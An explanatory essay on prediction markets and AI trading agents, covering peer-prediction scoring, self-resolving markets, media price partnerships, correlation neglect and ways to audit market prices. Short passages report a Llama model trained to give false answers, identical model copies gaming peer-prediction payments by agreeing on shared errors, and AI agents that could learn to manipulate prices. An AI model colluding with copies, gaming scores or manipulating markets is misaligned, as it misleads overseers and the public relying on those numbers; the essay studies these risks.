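Suppose yes and no are equally common, and independent raters who answer honestly agree 80% of the time. When rater A's answer matches rater B's, A earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. When they differ, A loses 0.92. An honest rater earns 0.19 per question on average, while one who guesses at random loses 0.22. If everybody answers yes to everything, A's answer doesn't help predict B's, so the payment is zero.

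Identical raters do much better. Two copies of a model that always give the same answer, sometimes yes and sometimes no, score log(1/0.5) = 0.69 on every question, including those they get wrong, once the predicting model has learned that they always match. This requires no collusion or deliberate misreporting, because the rule gives agreement based on a shared mistake the same score as agreement based on the truth.

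Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model to give false answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that earned high scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model was about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. However, the four raters were copies of one model, and only one was instructed to deceive. Its lies stood out because the other three were honest, but an error shared by all four would have gone unnoticed. The researchers' proofs cover only a rater that deceives alone, and they describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

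People can exploit such schemes too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 of them and found little good evidence that they work. In one experiment, online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. However, the experiment favored the flat fee because the game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort.

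A self-resolving market uses its last forecast as the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders take turns to report a probability, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment based on whether they moved the forecast toward the final one. If a trader moves it from p to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

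r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The final trader has seen every earlier report, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. But suppose the true answer is no, and copies of one model all believe there is a 90% chance of yes. The table compares the copies' payments with those of a better-informed trader whose report the later copies ignore.

| Trader | Change in the forecast | Payment if the final forecast of 0.9 decides | Payment if the true outcome decides |
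|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.37 | −1.61 |
| Better-informed trader | 0.9 to 0.2 | −1.15 | +2.08 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if traders are rational and each trader's information is independent of the others' once the truth is known. Copies of a model that have read the same article don't meet the independence condition. If each copy also treats its reading of the article as new evidence, the second copy will raise the forecast from 0.90 to 0.99.

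*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses a different problem: a seller of information can mislead a buyer by leaving out context. In the paper's example, one fact raises the buyer's estimate of an event from 10% to 40%, and a further fact would bring it back down to 20%. A seller who is paid according to how much the buyer's forecast appears to improve at the time will mention only the first fact. In a recursive market, other agents can add corrections, and then corrections to those corrections. The buyer pays only at the end, after judging how much each contribution improved the decision in light of everything the agents have revealed.

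The version designed for AI models uses model copies with identical information. A copy can profit by supplying a fact that another leaves out, but if all of them believe the same falsehood, none has a correction to sell. The researchers also give a case in which the market suppresses a correct answer because a misleading objection is cheap and rebutting it is too expensive.

### Checking AI markets against replications

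A platform can check a few answers properly instead of relying entirely on other raters. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this for students who grade each other's work. A teaching assistant marks some of the assignments, and students earn a reward for agreeing with those marks and a flat reward for grading the rest. This scheme gave stronger incentives than many forms of peer prediction, with fewer trusted marks. With AI raters, the scheme would work only if the checker didn't share their mistakes.

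Forecasts about scientific findings can be checked, because another team can repeat the study. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether 30 published findings in the social sciences would replicate. They had trained the trading agents, which weren't language models, on 402 earlier replications. Each agent looked for papers that resembled a past case and bought either "will replicate" or "will not replicate". In some markets only the agents traded, and in others researchers from the relevant field traded alongside them.

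The agent-only markets priced every finding between 0.61 and 0.76, but 13 of the 30 didn't replicate. The published prices allow a closer comparison.

| Market | Average price of findings that replicated | Average price of findings that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.249 |
| Agents and people | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.246 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and a price of 0.50 for every finding would have scored 0.25. People trading without agents scored 0.244 on 15 of the findings, and the agents alone scored 0.262 on the same 15. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets mostly match or beat agent-only ones, but the differences are small and 30 findings are too few to be sure. The markets ran in April 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how well current language models would do.

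*Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 89.4% accuracy reported for an earlier market of this type covered only about a third of the test findings. The agents didn't trade on the others, which were too unlike the cases they had trained on, so those findings had no estimate. In the April 2023 markets every finding had a price, and only the replications showed that the agents' prices barely separated the findings that held up from those that didn't.

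## How market prices reach the public and how people read them

Few people who see prediction market prices have ever traded in those markets. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 US adults in the fall of 2026, 7% said they had bet money on a prediction market. An Ipsos poll in March 2026 found that only 21% of Americans were familiar with such markets (Sataua 2026, *Most Americans oppose election betting*). People who don't trade see the price as a percentage on a screen. An error that began among AI agents can therefore reach people who don't know how the number was produced.

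### From the exchange to the screen

Journalists quoted prediction markets before news organizations had contracts with them. Since November 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi have signed many deals that put live prices into broadcasts and articles, according to CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026). Newsrooms hope to reach new audiences and earn licensing fees, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Financial websites and terminals have signed deals too, including Google Finance, according to InGame, and the London Stock Exchange Group's Workspace, according to Basar's *LSEG Workspace Integrates Kalshi Prediction Markets* (2026). *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives the dates of four of the largest deals.

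| Date | Prediction market | Partner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Galactic | Time, Sports Illustrated | Axios |
| November 2025 | Polymarket | Yahoo Finance | Axios |
| November 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket, separately | Google Finance | InGame |
| December 2, 2025 | Kalshi | CNN | Ibrahim and Zaki |
| December 4, 2025 | Kalshi | CNBC | Ibrahim and Zaki |
| January 7, 2026 | Polymarket | Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal | Ibrahim and Zaki |
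| March 17, 2026 | Kalshi | Fox | Ibrahim and Zaki |
| September 30, 2026 | Kalshi | CBS News | Sataua |
| November 2026 | Kalshi | LSEG Workspace | Basar |

Accounts of Fox's deal with Kalshi conflict. CJR wrote on April 2 that the two companies were reportedly still in talks. On April 8, Chepkova (2026), in *Kalshi Sells Prediction Market Data to Fox, Expanding Beyond Trading*, reported that odds on political events would appear on Fox's channels. But DeFi Rate's *Fox to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across Platforms, Excluding Politics* said that Fox News would keep the data out of its political and election coverage.

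The partners mostly keep the financial terms secret, but some have a clear interest in making the prices seem worth following. CNBC discloses that it owns a small stake in Kalshi and has a customer acquisition arrangement with it. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Rupar and Legum (2026) found at least 22 cases in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without this disclosure. Kalshi also sponsors CBS, according to Zhang (2026) in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*.

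Presenters can suggest that many people are behind a market price when the number is undisclosed and may be small. In January 2026, CNN's chief data analyst told viewers that the odds of the United States buying part of Greenland had risen from 12% to 36% in six days. His co-host said this meant that "a lot of people made bets", but Rupar and Legum point out that Kalshi doesn't disclose how many people bet. An analysis that Sataua cites found that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional elections had fewer than 100 wallets trading, and that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume.

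News coverage can also leave out the probability. A CNBC headline in June 2026 reported that traders said Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt would advance to the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles. Readers couldn't tell from the headline how much doubt the traders had. Pratt didn't advance, although one wrong result doesn't discredit the price.

### Which prices become news

Ibrahim and Zaki studied which price movements journalists report. They combined 173.7 million Polymarket trades with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets in 2024 and 2025. The articles contained 1,582 sentences that quoted a market's odds, and the researchers could trace 918 of these to a particular market. A language model did the first round of labeling. Two people who couldn't see its labels then checked a sample of 303 sentences, and each judged that about 98% of them quoted market odds.

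The researchers found 44,976 sharp, one-sided moves, in which the price changed by at least five percentage points while net buying or selling was among the heaviest 10% for that market in the previous 30 days. A crowd of similar AI agents reacting to the same report could cause such a move, but so could one rich trader or real news.

Ibrahim and Zaki could compare weeks that contained a sharp move in the odds with ordinary weeks for 951 markets. Among articles on a market's topic, the share that quoted its odds was about 33% higher after a sharp move. Leaving out citations from the same day as the move, some of which may have come before it, reduced the increase to 27%. In another statistical model, the citation rate was about 2.5 times the usual rate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect also varied by topic. Citation rates roughly doubled for sports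 and rose by 46% for politics, but rose by only 8% for cryptocurrency. They did not reliably increase for culture, weather or technology.

The best predictor of a citation was the market's prominence, measured by how much money people had already traded in it. The researchers had expected the size of a price move to matter most. A market one standard deviation more prominent than average had 84% higher odds of being cited within three days, while a move one standard deviation larger than average was associated with 17% higher odds.

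Someone who wants to plant a number in the news can move an obscure market cheaply, but journalists rarely quote such markets. To account for both, Ibrahim and Zaki divided the money that typically accompanied a five-point move by the chance that an article cited the market within a week.

| Market's prominence | Money behind a five-point move | Moves cited within a week | Money per cited move |
|---|---|---|---|
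| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second fifth | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Middle fifth | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth fifth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

On these figures, someone would have to move obscure markets about 180 times to expect one citation, compared with about 14 times for the most prominent markets. The expected cost is roughly $0.7–1.0 million in both cases, with wide margins of error. Cost varied much more by topic, from $293,000 per cited move in culture to $5.58 million in sports.

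A million dollars is too much for most traders but not for a government or a well-funded campaign. The true cost could be lower, because a manipulator can resell the contracts and may lose only a fraction of the money used to buy them. Other traders can take weeks to reverse a price change, which may also give the manipulator time to wait for a reporter to notice it. But the cost could also be higher, because many of the moves in the data probably followed real news that would have attracted reporters anyway, and journalists may ignore a price that jumps for no visible reason. The researchers could estimate the cost for only 43% of the contracts they examined.

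The study can't show that anyone manipulated a price. It also can't show that the price moves caused the coverage, since an event such as a debate can send traders and reporters to the same market on the same evening. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison between markets that moved and others on the same topic in the same week helps to account for news that affects all of them, but not for news such as a court ruling about one candidate. The data ends in December 2025, when CNN and CNBC announced their deals with Kalshi, so it reveals little about coverage under such partnerships. A live feed can put a price on air without a reporter deciding that it is newsworthy, so the pattern may be different now.

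### Hearing one price several times

CBS News and CNN both show prices from the same market, Kalshi. CBS shows them alongside its own polling, which Kalshi's traders have probably read. A viewer who hears on both channels that a candidate has a 62% chance of winning, and then sees a poll that favors the same candidate, may feel that three independent sources agree. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating related sources as independent.

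Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured this neglect with an estimation task. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each made an equally reliable estimate. Participants saw A's estimate directly, while three intermediaries reported on the others. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. For the other group, each intermediary averaged its computer's estimate with A's, much as newspapers might each add some reporting to the same press agency story.

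In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

| Group | Reports the participants saw | Plain average of the reports | Correct estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.95 |
| Overlapping reports | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 9.88 | 7.75 | 9.20 |

Both groups had the same information. Participants with overlapping reports knew that A had said 12 and that the first intermediary's 10.5 was an average, so they could work out that B had said 9. Most didn't fully correct for the overlap, and the typical answer went about two-thirds of the way toward the plain average. The container held 10 items, so the mistake helped in this case, but over ten rounds it cost participants money because they were paid for accuracy. In the published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann report average earnings of €10.25 in the group with overlapping reports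 and €12.92 in the other.

Tripling the reward didn't reduce the double counting of shared information, which suggests that participants weren't just saving effort. In a simpler version of the task, the typical participant didn't make this mistake. People also counted shared information twice when the researchers gave them two newspaper articles with related forecasts of German economic growth.

Trading didn't correct the mistake either. When 288 people bought and sold an asset after reading the same kinds of reports, prices were too high if computer A's estimate was high and too low if it was low. Double-counting can therefore distort a price before any journalist quotes it. An AI agent that treats an article quoting yesterday's price as new evidence may push today's price further in the same direction.

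No experiment seems to have tested how people react when several AI agents agree, and the recent work is theoretical. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) separates correlation neglect, which is failing to notice that sources overlap, from trusting AI too much. Suppose a person and an AI have equally good evidence, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each source should then get two-thirds of the weight it would get alone. Someone who misses the overlap gives both full weight. If that person also discounts the AI's answer by a third out of distrust, the AI's answer gets the right weight, but the person's own evidence still gets too much. General warnings to trust AI less may therefore not correct correlation neglect.

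When there are many advisers, assuming that they err independently can greatly understate the chance that they are all wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about 5 questions in 100 million. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores that decided whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong on about 1.5 questions in 100.

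According to *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, an owner of several news outlets can mislead readers who treat the outlets as independent, even if those readers correctly judge each outlet's reliability. The owner's power to mislead grows with the number of outlets. An operator of many trading agents might benefit in the same way if readers took the agents' trades for separate opinions.

Connections between sources also matter in disputes over who deserves credit for a forecast. The day after the November 2026 midterm elections, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, claimed that the crowd had beaten the experts. The election forecaster Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break." LoGiurato (2026) reports in *Kalshi’s Curious Credit Grab* that other forecasters said Kalshi was selling a track record that largely belonged to others. If traders rely on published forecasts, the forecasters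 deserve part of the credit for an accurate price, and a price that agrees with their forecasts is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

### When acting on a price changes what it means

A market price can change the event it describes because people act on it. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on how this happens. A company may cancel a planned takeover after its share price falls. Credit-rating agencies consider share prices, and their ratings affect how easily a company can borrow. Bank regulators also watch prices closely.

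A price change can have substantial effects even when there is no good reason for it. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, studied price changes caused by investors withdrawing money from mutual funds. They found that a fall in a company's valuation from the upper to the lower quartile raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with a usual chance of 6%. Goldstein (2019), in *Learning from Market Prices*, cites a study in which companies cut their own investment after similar shocks to other companies' prices. If AI agents sold a share because of a false report, companies might not build factories they otherwise would have built.

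Bond and colleagues distinguish between how well a price forecasts value and whether decision-makers can learn what they need from it. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $100 if the bank is sound, $60 if it is weak and $20 if it is failing. The government rescues failing banks, which raises the value of their shares to $60. Traders who know that a bank is failing and expect a rescue will pay $60. The price correctly forecasts the shares' value, but a regulator who sees it can't tell whether the bank is weak or failing, and so whether it needs rescuing. If the regulator decides against a rescue, a failing bank's shares will fall to $20 and the forecast will be wrong.

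A central bank that relied on market forecasts of inflation would have a similar problem. If traders trusted the bank to prevent any threatened rise in inflation, their forecast would stay on target and give no warning. Officials therefore need information of their own. But a regulator who can look at prices has less reason to gather it, and Bond and colleagues cite models in which this can leave the regulator knowing less overall. More capable AI traders wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the traders in the bank example already know everything.

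Expected reactions to a price can also keep bad news out of it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a trader learns that its planned factory would lose money and reduce their value to $80. The trader could borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for about $20 less. But if the sales lower the price and the managers respond by canceling the factory, the shares may be worth $98. The trader would then make only $2 a share, perhaps less than the cost of trading, and might not sell. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang conclude in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that this makes bad news reach prices more slowly than good news.

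A trader who knows nothing about a company can exploit its managers' reaction to the share price. In a model by Goldstein and Guembel that Bond and colleagues describe, the trader sells borrowed shares, the managers take the falling price for bad news, and they cancel a project that would have been profitable. The cancellation makes the company less valuable, so the trader profits. Buying doesn't work the same way, because it encourages the company to invest too much, which lowers the value of the shares the trader has bought. An AI agent that learns by trial and error could discover this strategy, as Byrd's trading program did with social media posts.

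### Believing a number that gives no reasons

The 43% chance that CNN reported for Greenland came without reasons, and it had no author who could supply them. It may not have matched any trader's opinion, since a market price needn't equal even the traders' average belief. Anyone who believes such a number needs some other justification.

One possibility is to treat a market price like a witness's testimony. People believe a witness who was in a position to know, has little reason to lie and can answer questions. Ibrahim and Zaki lean towards this view, arguing that quoting odds is closer to quoting a source than to citing a measurement. They say journalists should therefore name the market and give the contract's wording, the time, the recent trading volume and whether unusually one-sided trading had just moved the price. This is sensible advice, but it treats the price as testimony when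 nobody in the market has vouched for it. A trader might at most defend one purchase, and may have made it as insurance or for fun.

It can be easier to find out why AI agents traded than why humans did, because many agents write down their reasoning before they trade. In one of Galanis's markets, a correct price came from an agent's mistake, which could be seen only in the log. But an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its trade, and owners have little incentive to publish them. Questioning ten copies of a model also provides far less independent evidence than questioning ten different traders.

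The other possibility is to treat the price like an instrument reading. People trust a thermometer without an explanation because it responds to temperature and has been right in similar conditions. A track record can likewise justify trusting prices on recurring questions, such as interest rate decisions, but a contract on buying Greenland has few precedents to check it against. Markets also differ from thermometers because people can pay to move the price.

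AI agents make it harder to rely on a market's past record, because a company can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight, and the record then reflects a model that is no longer in use. However, researchers can test AI agents in a way they can't test a human crowd. They can give the same agents the same evidence again, change one fact and see whether the price responds as it should. A price made by AI agents is therefore better compared to an instrument's reading than to a person's word, since people can test the agents but can't hold them responsible for what they say. The comparison justifies believing the price only if somebody has tested the models that are now trading.

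Optimists argue that people can use an accurate number without an explanation of it. In Hayek's example, tin users responded correctly to the price without knowing why tin was scarce. Bond and colleagues cite evidence that futures prices improved on traditional weather forecasts, and that prediction markets are the most efficient way to predict elections. Michael Selig, who chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has said that prediction markets can "serve as an important check on our news media", according to CJR.

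Reasons can also mislead people. When most of the agents in Begin and colleagues' tests were hostile, debates reached the right answer less often than markets did. Someone who rejects a reliable price until they hear a convincing explanation may end up believing whoever is most persuasive.

A market's track record is a better guide for someone who checks its prices regularly than for someone who sees only the prices that make the news. Journalists quote a market more often after a sharp, one-sided move, so the prices they quote aren't a random sample. A market could be well calibrated across all its prices but poorly calibrated across the ones journalists quote. Researchers could check this by measuring calibration on quoted prices alone.

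Even an accurate number may not be enough to act on. Tin users needed only the price because it was what they would have to pay. Knowing only the chance of a rate rise can also help a household a lot in choosing a mortgage. But a regulator who sees a 20% chance that a bank will fail has to choose between lending it money, replacing its managers and leaving it alone, and the right choice depends on why the traders are worried.

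## How a reader can audit a price

Outsiders rarely know which models are trading in a market, but they can usually get its past prices and results, and often its trades. These records are enough to test how far to trust today's price. Suppose a contract on whether a drug regulator will approve a new medicine by June 30 trades at 80 cents, and a hospital manager is deciding whether to plan for the approval. The contract and its figures are invented.

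### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, the manager collects settled contracts on earlier drug approvals that traded at about 80 cents at the same stage, say a month before the deadline, and counts how many paid out.

Prediction markets generally do well on this test. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) summarizes a study by Dickerson and colleagues of about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but systematically too high or too low in some important subjects. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, adds that forecasts were well calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

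But calibration alone doesn't make a price useful. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) describes a sports market that prices every team at 50%, which is calibrated because half of all teams win. Another market prices one team in each game at 100% and is wrong 1% of the time. Its calibration is slightly worse, but it is far more useful.

A reader can split the Brier score into three parts that separate these qualities. The first step is to sort the contracts into groups by price. Group k has n_k contracts at a price of p_k, and a share o_k of them pay out. Across all N contracts, the share that pays out is ō.

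Brier score = Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)²/N − Σ n_k(o_k − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō)

The first part is miscalibration, the gap between prices and results. The second is resolution, which measures how well the prices separate events that happen from events that don't. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions and equals the score of a baseline that gives every question the same forecast, ō.

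| Sports market | Miscalibration | Resolution | Baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A certain winner named, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Real markets also differ more in resolution than in calibration. The next table combines Le's figures for two subjects on Kalshi with figures from *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), which studies markets that people open about their own goals.

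| Markets | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| People's own goals | 0.004 | 0.146 | 0.105 |
| Other markets in the same study | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.049 |

Kalshi's political prices improved on the simple baseline by about half, compared with a quarter for its sports prices, even though the sports prices were better calibrated. A reader who checked only calibration would therefore trust the less informative prices more. Readers can use past results to correct miscalibration, but the correction can't add information that the prices lack.

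The baseline also has to suit the questions. If an exchange has 100 contracts with an average score of 0.20 and adds 900 that trade at 97 cents and always pay out, its overall score improves to about 0.02, even though the prices on the original 100 are no better. Decker therefore compared markets with other forecasts of the same events, and found that markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are also market prices.

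### How many results are enough

Suppose the manager finds 100 earlier contracts priced at 0.80, and 72 of them paid out. If the prices were right, about 80 should have. The standard error, which measures how much the share would vary by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, so the observed share of 0.72 is two standard errors low. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20, which is some evidence against the price. The evidence is weaker if the manager checked ten price levels and reported only the worst, because the chance of finding at least one such gap would be about 40% even if all the prices were right.

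The calculation also assumes 100 separate events. If the contracts cover only 40 drugs, with several deadlines for each, and all the contracts on a drug settle the same way, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/40) = 0.063. The result is then only 1.3 standard errors low, which is unremarkable.

Treating trades on the same event as independent can greatly exaggerate the evidence in large studies. When Le allowed for links between these trades, the standard errors became about 50 times as large. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, Polymarket contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1 cents per dollar when every event had equal weight.

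Comparisons from the US midterm elections of November 2026 have the same problem. The table shows Brier scores for final forecasts.

| Question | Polymarket | Other forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Winners of 415 House races | 0.0249 | 0.0285 (FLIPR, Nate Silver's statistical model) |
| Winners of 16 Senate races | 0.101 | 0.086 (Good Judgment's Superforecasters) |
| Control of the House | 0.003 | 0.0003 (FiftyPlusOne's statistical model) |
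| Control of the Senate | 0.056 | 0.043 (FiftyPlusOne's statistical model) |

The House comparison comes from *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (Mark's Math, 2026), which uses a method any reader can copy. It draws 415 races at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two scores. It does this 100,000 times, and the spread of the differences gives a standard error of 0.0024. Polymarket's lead of 0.0036 is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because one national swing affected every race.

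The Senate scores are from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Good Judgment sells the forecasts it was scoring, and its lead is based on 16 races decided on the same day. The figures for control of each chamber are from Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). Morris is one of the people behind the FiftyPlusOne model and so also has an interest in the result. Over the 95 days from August 1, FiftyPlusOne's forecasts beat Polymarket's every day for the Senate and on 93 days for the House. But all of these daily scores depend on only two results. Democrats won both chambers, so the better score each day went to whichever forecaster gave them a higher chance of winning.

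A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day, when the polls were out of date. Together, these comparisons suggest that Polymarket's prices were about as good as the leading alternatives, but they don't show that any forecaster is the best.

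A reader can also check how a study defines calibration. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) covers 679 of Polymarket's largest markets and describes 515 of them as well calibrated. A contract qualified if its price a week before settlement was within 25 cents of its final payout. A contract priced at 70 cents can never qualify, because it misses by either 30 or 70 cents, even if 70% was the right estimate. The measure also counts Donald Trump's 2024 victory, priced at about 67 cents, as a failure. The result usefully shows that most of these markets were close to the right answer a week early, but it doesn't measure calibration.

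### Whether an old record still applies

The manager should compare the contract with others on the same kind of event at the same stage, because the same price can imply different chances. A price of 80 cents means odds of 4 to 1. Le estimated a power for each subject and stage, and raising the odds to that power gives a corrected chance. For political contracts one week to one month before closing, the power is 1.83 and the corrected chance is about 93%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the power is 0.69 and the corrected chance is about 72%. This calculation leaves out a smaller correction for prices that are generally too high or too low.

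The traders must also be similar, which is harder to check. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports research suggesting that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy, funded by the majority's losses. If AI agents copied these skilled traders so quickly that their research stopped making money, the market's record could become misleading even if nearly all the other traders stayed. If AI agents instead replaced the losing majority, the skilled traders might have nobody to profit from and leave.

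Price quoting is also concentrated in a few accounts. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that among accounts that posted offers others later accepted, the top 1% handled 84% of that side of the trading. If those accounts switched to new software, prices could respond differently to news even though a reader would see the same accounts trading.

The manager can split the record at the date when AI agents seem to have taken over most of the trading, but the recent part may be too short to help much. The manager would need about 225 independent contracts from each period, at that price alone, to detect a fall from 80% to 72% with a gap of two standard errors. The published studies don't solve this problem, because Le's data ends in December 2025, Mancino and colleagues' ends in March 2026, and neither study separates prices made mainly by AI agents from the rest.

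### Whether a price improves on one model's forecast

If most of the traders run on one model, a reader might get nearly the same information by asking that model directly. This can be tested:

1. Choose contracts that haven't settled, and record their prices.
2. At the same time, ask a model for the chance of each event without letting it see the price.
3. After the contracts settle, calculate the Brier scores of the prices (B_p) and of the model's forecasts (B_m), and the average squared gap between the two (D).
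4. Find the mix of price and forecast that would have had the lowest Brier score.

The best weight on the price is

w = ½ + (B_m − B_p)/(2D)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A weight near 0 means that the price added nothing to the model's forecast, and a weight near 1 means the reverse.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of regression in *AIA Forecaster*, using forecasts from a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents each search for news and estimate a probability. A supervising agent looks up facts they disagree about, and a last step moves the answer further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. The regression gave opposite results on the two sets of questions the researchers used.

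| | FB-Market | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 76, from public prediction markets | 1,610, from 322 actively traded markets at five dates each |
| Brier score of the system's forecasts | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the prices | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the forecast (95% range) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% range) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
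| Brier score of the mix | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On FB-Market, the prices added nothing measurable. On MarketLiquid, they were better than the forecasts, but a mix of the two was better still.

The kind of market probably explains part of the difference. MarketLiquid contains only actively traded contracts on politics, economics and technology, whose prices should be harder to beat. Chance may also explain some of it, because FB-Market has only 76 questions, which makes its range for the price's weight wide enough to slightly overlap MarketLiquid's.

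The FB-Market result may also have a simpler cause. Elsewhere in the paper, the system scores 0.085 on these questions without seeing the market price and 0.075 after seeing it. The regression lists the system's score as 0.075, so it may have used forecasts that already included the price's information, which would leave the price little to add. A reader who repeats the test should therefore take care to hide prices from the system. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in tests where the system wasn't meant to see prices, but a news article that quotes the odds could still reveal them.

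When researchers test a model on past events, its search tools can also reveal the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, although removing the suspicious ones hardly changed the scores. Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the prices scored 0.111. With so few markets, that difference is too small to be conclusive.

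One answer from a model isn't enough to check a price, because its answers vary from run to run. On 498 questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. In another test, most of the gain from averaging came from the first five runs.

The test works poorly when the price and the forecast are almost identical, as they are likely to be if copies of the same model set the price. If they typically differ by about 3 percentage points, D is 0.001, and a difference of only 0.0005 between their Brier scores changes the weight by 0.25. The weight then means little, but the small gap between price and forecast shows that the reader could have had nearly the same number without the market.

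### Whether the errors are shared

The same three figures give a rough estimate of the error correlation between the price and the model. If neither is too high or too low on average, the correlation is

ρ = (B_p + B_m − D)/(2√(B_p × B_m))

The scores and weights for MarketLiquid imply that the price and the forecast typically differed by about 21 percentage points, yet the formula gives a correlation of about 0.8. As in Spiro's study, the correlation is so high partly because the formula measures errors against outcomes.

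To correct for this, the reader can estimate the score of a perfect forecaster who knew the true chance of every event. This score isn't zero. For events with an 80% chance, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Call the perfect forecaster's average score f:

ρ = [(B_p + B_m − D)/2 − f]/√((B_p − f)(B_m − f))

Nobody can observe f, and the estimated correlation depends heavily on it. For MarketLiquid, the correlation would be about 0.6 if f were 0.06 but about 0.2 if f were 0.09. An audit should therefore give a wide range for the correlation, and the formula for the effective number of forecasters (N_eff) will then give a wide range too.

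The reader can avoid this difficulty by finding human forecasts of the same events that were about as accurate as the model's, then checking whether prices were closer to the human forecasts or the model's. If prices were much closer to the model's, the traders probably share its errors. However, the agents in the market may have private data or special instructions, so using the public version of a model can make them look more or less alike than they are.

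### How easily someone could move the price

On an exchange, a reader can estimate the cost of moving a price by adding up what it would cost to accept every open offer between the current price and the target. The actual cost may be higher if new traders step in, or lower if traders cancel their offers.

Heavy trading doesn't necessarily make a market more accurate. Decker studied what happened when Polymarket traders won a bet and spent some of the money in other markets they already used. Winning was partly luck, so the extra money was close to randomly assigned. In the short run, the money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Qin and Yang even found that markets with a wider gap between buying and selling prices had better Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy. They suggest this is because specialists do most of the trading in obscure markets.

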